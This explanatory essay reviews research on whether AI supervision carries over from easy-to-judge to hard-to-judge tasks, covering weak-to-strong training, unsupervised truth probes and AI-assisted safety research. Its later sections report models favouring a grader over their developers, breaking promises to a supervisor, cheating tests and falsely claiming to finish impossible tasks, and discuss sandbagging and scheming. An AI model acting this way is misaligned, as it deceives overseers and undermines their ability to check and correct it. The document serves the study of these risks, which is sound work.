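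Even the lowest probability helps only if the network is less confident where it is wrong. Training gives little reason to expect this on inputs longer than the training examples. A network that gets every short sum right improves its training score by moving its probabilities towards 1, and no example teaches it to be less certain about long sums. Engineers can rescale the probabilities to match the error rate on questions they can check, but the same correction may be wrong for questions they can't.

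*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* compares confidence scores with signals from inside the model, and concludes that signals tied to the steps the model uses to solve a task robustly predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But someone must first identify those steps, which is much easier for a task that people already understand.

With a looped network, a user can also run one more pass and see whether the answer changes. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* measured how often answers changed in binary addition. Answers settled sooner in networks trained with a randomly varied number of passes, and those networks were accurate over a wider range of stopping points. An answer that keeps changing is a reason for doubt, but a network can also settle on a wrong answer.

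Users can also compare separately trained networks. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that the share of new images on which two image classifiers disagreed was about the same as the share each got wrong. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that an answer given by 80% of them is right 80% of the time. Under certain training conditions, the rates also matched on many, but not all, kinds of unfamiliar images.

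Disagreement need not match the error rate on long sums. If two networks each get 10% of sums wrong, independently, and never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 19% of sums. Disagreement then overstates the error rate, which at least errs on the side of caution. Shared errors, like those the vote failed to remove in Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment, make disagreement understate the error rate.

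When two networks give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement sets a lower limit on their errors even without an answer key. If they disagree on a share d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. Comparing the best of Zhou and colleagues' networks with one of the two that failed would have shown disagreement on nearly every 100-digit sum, so at least one of them had to be wrong about half the time or more. The comparison wouldn't have shown which one, and agreement on every sum would have set no upper limit on their errors.

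## Does training on easy-to-judge tasks carry over to tasks people cannot judge?

What people can judge usually limits how well they can supervise AI systems, regardless of input length. Teachers can reliably grade answers to school science questions, but nobody can yet reliably grade an argument that a new AI system is safe. This would matter less if training models on questions people can grade also made them more accurate on questions people can't. Researchers began testing this on language models in 2023 and 2024, and the early results were encouraging.

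### From school science to college science

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave a language model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. They took the questions from four public datasets, covering school science, high-school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems, and sorted them by difficulty using measures such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In some experiments the model had eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, and in others it trained on 160.

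Let U be the model's accuracy on hard questions with no examples, E its accuracy after easy examples, and H its accuracy after hard ones. The share of the gap that easy examples recover is

(E − U) / (H − U).

For instance, if the three accuracies were 50%, 58% and 60%, the share would be 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found shares between 70% and 100%. The share only compares two kinds of training, so it can be 100% even if the model gets many hard questions wrong.

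Training on easy examples sometimes worked better than training on hard ones. Hard questions are more expensive to label, and their labels contain more mistakes. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard college questions. Easy examples helped less as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

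*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trained an evaluator to score the steps of solutions to competition problems, which were rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. It used human annotations only for levels 1 to 3, then had the evaluator score attempts at level 4 and 5 problems. When the evaluator ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem, a model with 34 billion weights reached 52.5% on a standard set of 500 problems. When the evaluator's scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion weights reached 34.0%. Current models solve much harder problems, but the design is still relevant. The evaluator's training may have carried over because steps in hard solutions often resemble steps in easy ones.

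*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) disputes the optimistic view that training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. It ranked questions from six test sets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each set into ten groups by difficulty, and trained models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group did poorly on the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model with no extra training.

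Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Among the competition problems, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models, so a set that people consider hard may contain many questions that are easy for models. Human difficulty matters more for supervision because it determines which labels people can supply. The later study also started from models already trained to follow instructions, whereas most of Hase and colleagues' main results came from a model without such training, which may have benefited more from a few examples.

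*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on problems that correspond to graphs of points and links. Most ways of training on small graphs also raised accuracy on larger ones, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

### Labels from a weaker model

In those experiments the easy labels were mostly correct. A person supervising a very capable AI system might give it many wrong labels. Burns and colleagues imitated this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed between the small model and the same large model trained on correct labels.

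| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Best change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in stages |
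| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | Improved by about 10–20% after extra training on unrated conversations |

The large models almost always did better than their supervisors. But the weakest result came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies supervise chatbots. No single change worked well on all three tasks.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and they began to fit the supervisors' errors during their first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment improved the results significantly, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to find that moment. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes. This is only partly reassuring, because these students had never trained specifically to imitate small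 models, while future models will have read a great deal of text in which people express mistaken judgements.

### What the model already knew

Ten answers to four-option multiple-choice questions contain at most 20 bits of information, which is too little to teach college chemistry, and the wording of third-grade questions doesn't teach it either. The model must have learned it in pretraining, when it learned to predict enormous amounts of text. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, at every level of difficulty.

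The addition networks started from random weights, so they had to learn the whole procedure from their training examples. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about both easy and hard chemistry, so it only has to learn which of its abilities the examples require.

Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples only show the model the format of the answer. They tried trivially simple examples in the same format and found that accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were. They couldn't rule out that the pretraining text contained some hard questions with their answers.

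Burns and colleagues offer some evidence that such leaks aren't the whole explanation. They took image networks that had learned only from unlabeled pictures, and so hadn't been taught the categories. They then trained a classifier on top of these networks with labels from AlexNet, a much weaker network, and recovered roughly 40–60% of the gap.

If this account is right, training on easy questions can carry over to hard ones when the model already has the ability to answer the hard ones and the training examples teach it to "give the true answer" rather than follow another rule that fits the examples. Pretraining is more likely to provide the ability to answer college chemistry questions than a safety question that no human has answered. It may also make the model less likely to learn to give the true answer, because a model that has read human opinions on many subjects can represent the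 rule "say what an educated person would say".

### When truth isn't the most obvious pattern

Canavan and colleagues tested the second condition with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The methods they tested had to separate true statements from false ones using labelled easy examples, unlabelled hard ones, or both. Several used a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from a model's internal values.

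Contrast-consistent search adds "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to another, then looks for a probe that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. A probe that tracks truth would do this, since exactly one copy is true, but so would a probe that tracks any other property only one copy has, such as agreeing with a character in the prompt. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the copies differ most. A third method trains a probe on correct labels for very simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

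The researchers first added distractions to arithmetic problems. When they added a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, accuracy fell by less than five points with extra punctuation and by less than two with a change of tense.

More natural distractions had larger effects. In one test, the question in the prompt was whether a political statement was factually correct, and the distraction was political leaning. In another, the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, and the distraction was toxicity. The table shows whether each method's answers matched the question better than they matched the distraction. The last column is from a test on computer commands, in which the methods were trained on data that was 99% or 100% safe and then had to rank safe sequences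 above malicious ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Answered the question about facts | Answered the question about explicitness | Ranking of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the model's own earlier labels | No | Yes | 0.75 or less |
| Contrast-consistent search | No | No | 0.75 or less |
| PCA, one direction | No | No | 0.75 or less |
| PCA, many directions combined | Yes | No | 0.75 or less |
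| Probe trained on easy labels | No | No | 0.87 with the larger model, 0.67 with the smaller |
| Contrast-consistent search with easy labels | No | No | 0.75 or less |

The probe trained on easy labels did well on the commands because it never used the unbalanced data. Unbalanced data didn't always hurt performance. On arithmetic, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, but about as well as usual or better when trained only on wrong ones.

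The final test mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the opinions, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from the arithmetic. If a method was equally confident about both, half the variation would come from the arithmetic. That share was below 60% for every method, including some that were good at the arithmetic itself. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports in its summary that the method that reused the model's own labels marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

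No method was reliable on all three problems, and even these results benefited from answers that a real user wouldn't have. A probe trained without labels finds a direction but doesn't show which end means "true", so the researchers chose the end that scored better. But the models were small by current standards and answered without written reasoning, and the study didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. A stronger model might also follow the wording of the prompt more closely.

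### Learning to satisfy the grader

Companies now train models extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever scores well will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

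The researchers used a language model to write two sets of fictional memos, articles and papers, thousands in all. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the copies' code. If each copy writes in the style that the grader prefers in its documents, its beliefs about the grader are guiding its behaviour.

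The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed little.

They repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

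| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. The 9% alone would have given a tester a poor idea of how that version would behave under a different grader.

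To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The method may therefore be biased towards the grader for some models. A constant bias wouldn't explain why o3's apparent preference for the grader grew during training, although the growth was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the others. The results also don't give a rate for the o3 that OpenAI released, since the versions tested had no safety training.

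This is experimental evidence for something like the human simulator, the reporter that gives the answer its checkers would accept. Such a model's training gives little indication of what it will do on tasks without a grader. Adding more graded tasks may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on those too.

The response that wins approval also differs from the true one on tasks that nobody can complete, because the only honest response is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which someone who assigns an open research problem doesn't know.

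### Could a model hide an ability?

A model might also perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a hypothesis that would limit this danger. He suggests that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and isn't wildly superhuman, and people can check whether the task has been done, they can use existing training methods to get the model to do it. His example is a computer that displays a blue banana only if somebody has hacked it. The trainers don't know how to hack the computer, but they can easily see whether the banana has appeared.

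The argument for the hypothesis is that the ability is already in the model's weights, and training can reward any change that brings it out. The main difficulty is getting the first success, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. When people can do the task themselves, they can train the model on demonstrations, but they can't demonstrate a hack they don't know.

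Carlsmith suggests that a model trying to hide an ability might not know which tasks people can already do, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If it guessed wrong, people could train it on demonstrations and change the motives it was protecting, so hiding the ability might be too risky. In that case people would be relying more on the model's uncertainty than on the power of training. He is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and notes that its usefulness depends on whether people can recognise the exceptions beforehand.

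Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't directly cover the questions that matter most here. When nobody can tell which safety proposals would work, trainers can only reward proposals that look good. The hypothesis does suggest an indirect route, in which models that people can rely on for checkable tasks could help them check more tasks, such as finding security flaws in other systems' work, though each extension to new tasks would still need a check that somebody can trust.

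### AI systems that do safety research

Some researchers hope to use AI systems to work out how to make more capable systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of these systems works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the new generation starts work on the one after it. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if none of the systems is scheming, because the work depends on judgements that people often get wrong without noticing.

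A training proxy is a task that is related to the true task but easier to train for. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since trainers can score those predictions. A model that became good at the proxy might have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, it may have learned only to predict the results of flawed tests.

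Trainers can't tell which has happened, because they have no score for the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory good enough to predict when training carries over or find better ways to judge the true task.

Debate and similar methods are meant to improve judgement by splitting a question into parts. Some parts will still be difficult, such as how much we can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small, artificially misaligned one. Splitting the question can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

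Combining the separate judgements into an overall estimate can also introduce error. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that would make them all miss the model. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 10%. An estimate that treated the errors as independent would be far too confident, even though each study could be sound by its own standards. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same weights and training.

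People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch when AI systems do the research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

Science usually corrects its errors over time, but an overconfident safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

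The risk grows when each generation of systems assesses the next. If every assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a system, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a wrongly approved system would then help to assess its successor. Similarly, when networks trained on their own unfiltered labels, errors at one length spread to the next.

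### The case for broader training

Bowkis and colleagues contrast their argument with a view they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to tasks nobody can check. Amodei compares this with the history of pretraining in an interview, *Dario Amodei* (Patel, 2026). OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow range of text, and its abilities carried over poorly to other kinds. Its successor learned from a broad range of web pages and could do things nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning expands from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

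He says this kind of transfer is already substantial. But he also says his one fundamental uncertainty is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. In the bad case he describes, models master every task that can be checked but only some of the rest.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that the apparent successes involve tasks people can judge. Models write well, for example, but readers can recognise good writing even if they can't define it, so their ratings are a useful training signal. People can also judge the outcomes in Amodei's examples, though the feedback is slow and expensive. A Mars mission eventually succeeds or fails, and other laboratories can test a discovery.

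Training on a wider range of tasks could also strengthen a model's tendency to try to please the grader, because that strategy works on nearly all of them. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to favour it for this reason. Broader training does make it harder for a model to succeed with tricks that work on only one task, which supports Amodei's view. But it can make a model more capable on unfamiliar tasks without making its answers more truthful where graders are mistaken.

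Bowkis and colleagues show that nobody can directly measure whether training on easy-to-judge tasks carries over to tasks people cannot judge. They do not show that it fails to carry over, or estimate how often it would fail. Experiments on tasks with hidden answers can at least make a guess better informed.

### Tests with the answers hidden

Such an experiment should give the training method only what a real user would have. The experimenters should not use correct labels to decide when to stop training, as Burns and colleagues did in their most favourable comparison, or to decide which end of a probe's output means "true". They can fix every choice beforehand and use the answers only to calculate the final score. They can also include problems that tidy test sets leave out, such as misleading patterns, very rare failures, and questions without answers.

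Bowkis and colleagues recommend another option, which is to withhold expertise. In sandwiching, for example, non-specialists supervise the AI system and specialists only score the result. To resemble safety research, the tasks should involve many pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. Even so, a method that helps non-specialists match specialists may not help specialists improve.

Finished research can supply questions that were difficult for specialists too. Experimenters can take a project that ended after a model's training data was collected, give the model the early notes, code and meeting records, and ask it to continue the work or predict the results. Using an older model gives them more finished projects to choose from, but older models are less capable. They have to make sure that the notes don't reveal the conclusion and that nobody chose the project because it turned out neatly.

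Bowkis and colleagues also propose a test in which one team has an AI system hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. The first team knows where every planted mistake is, so the experimenters can measure how many and what kinds of planted mistakes the second team misses. The count won't include mistakes already in the papers that neither team noticed.
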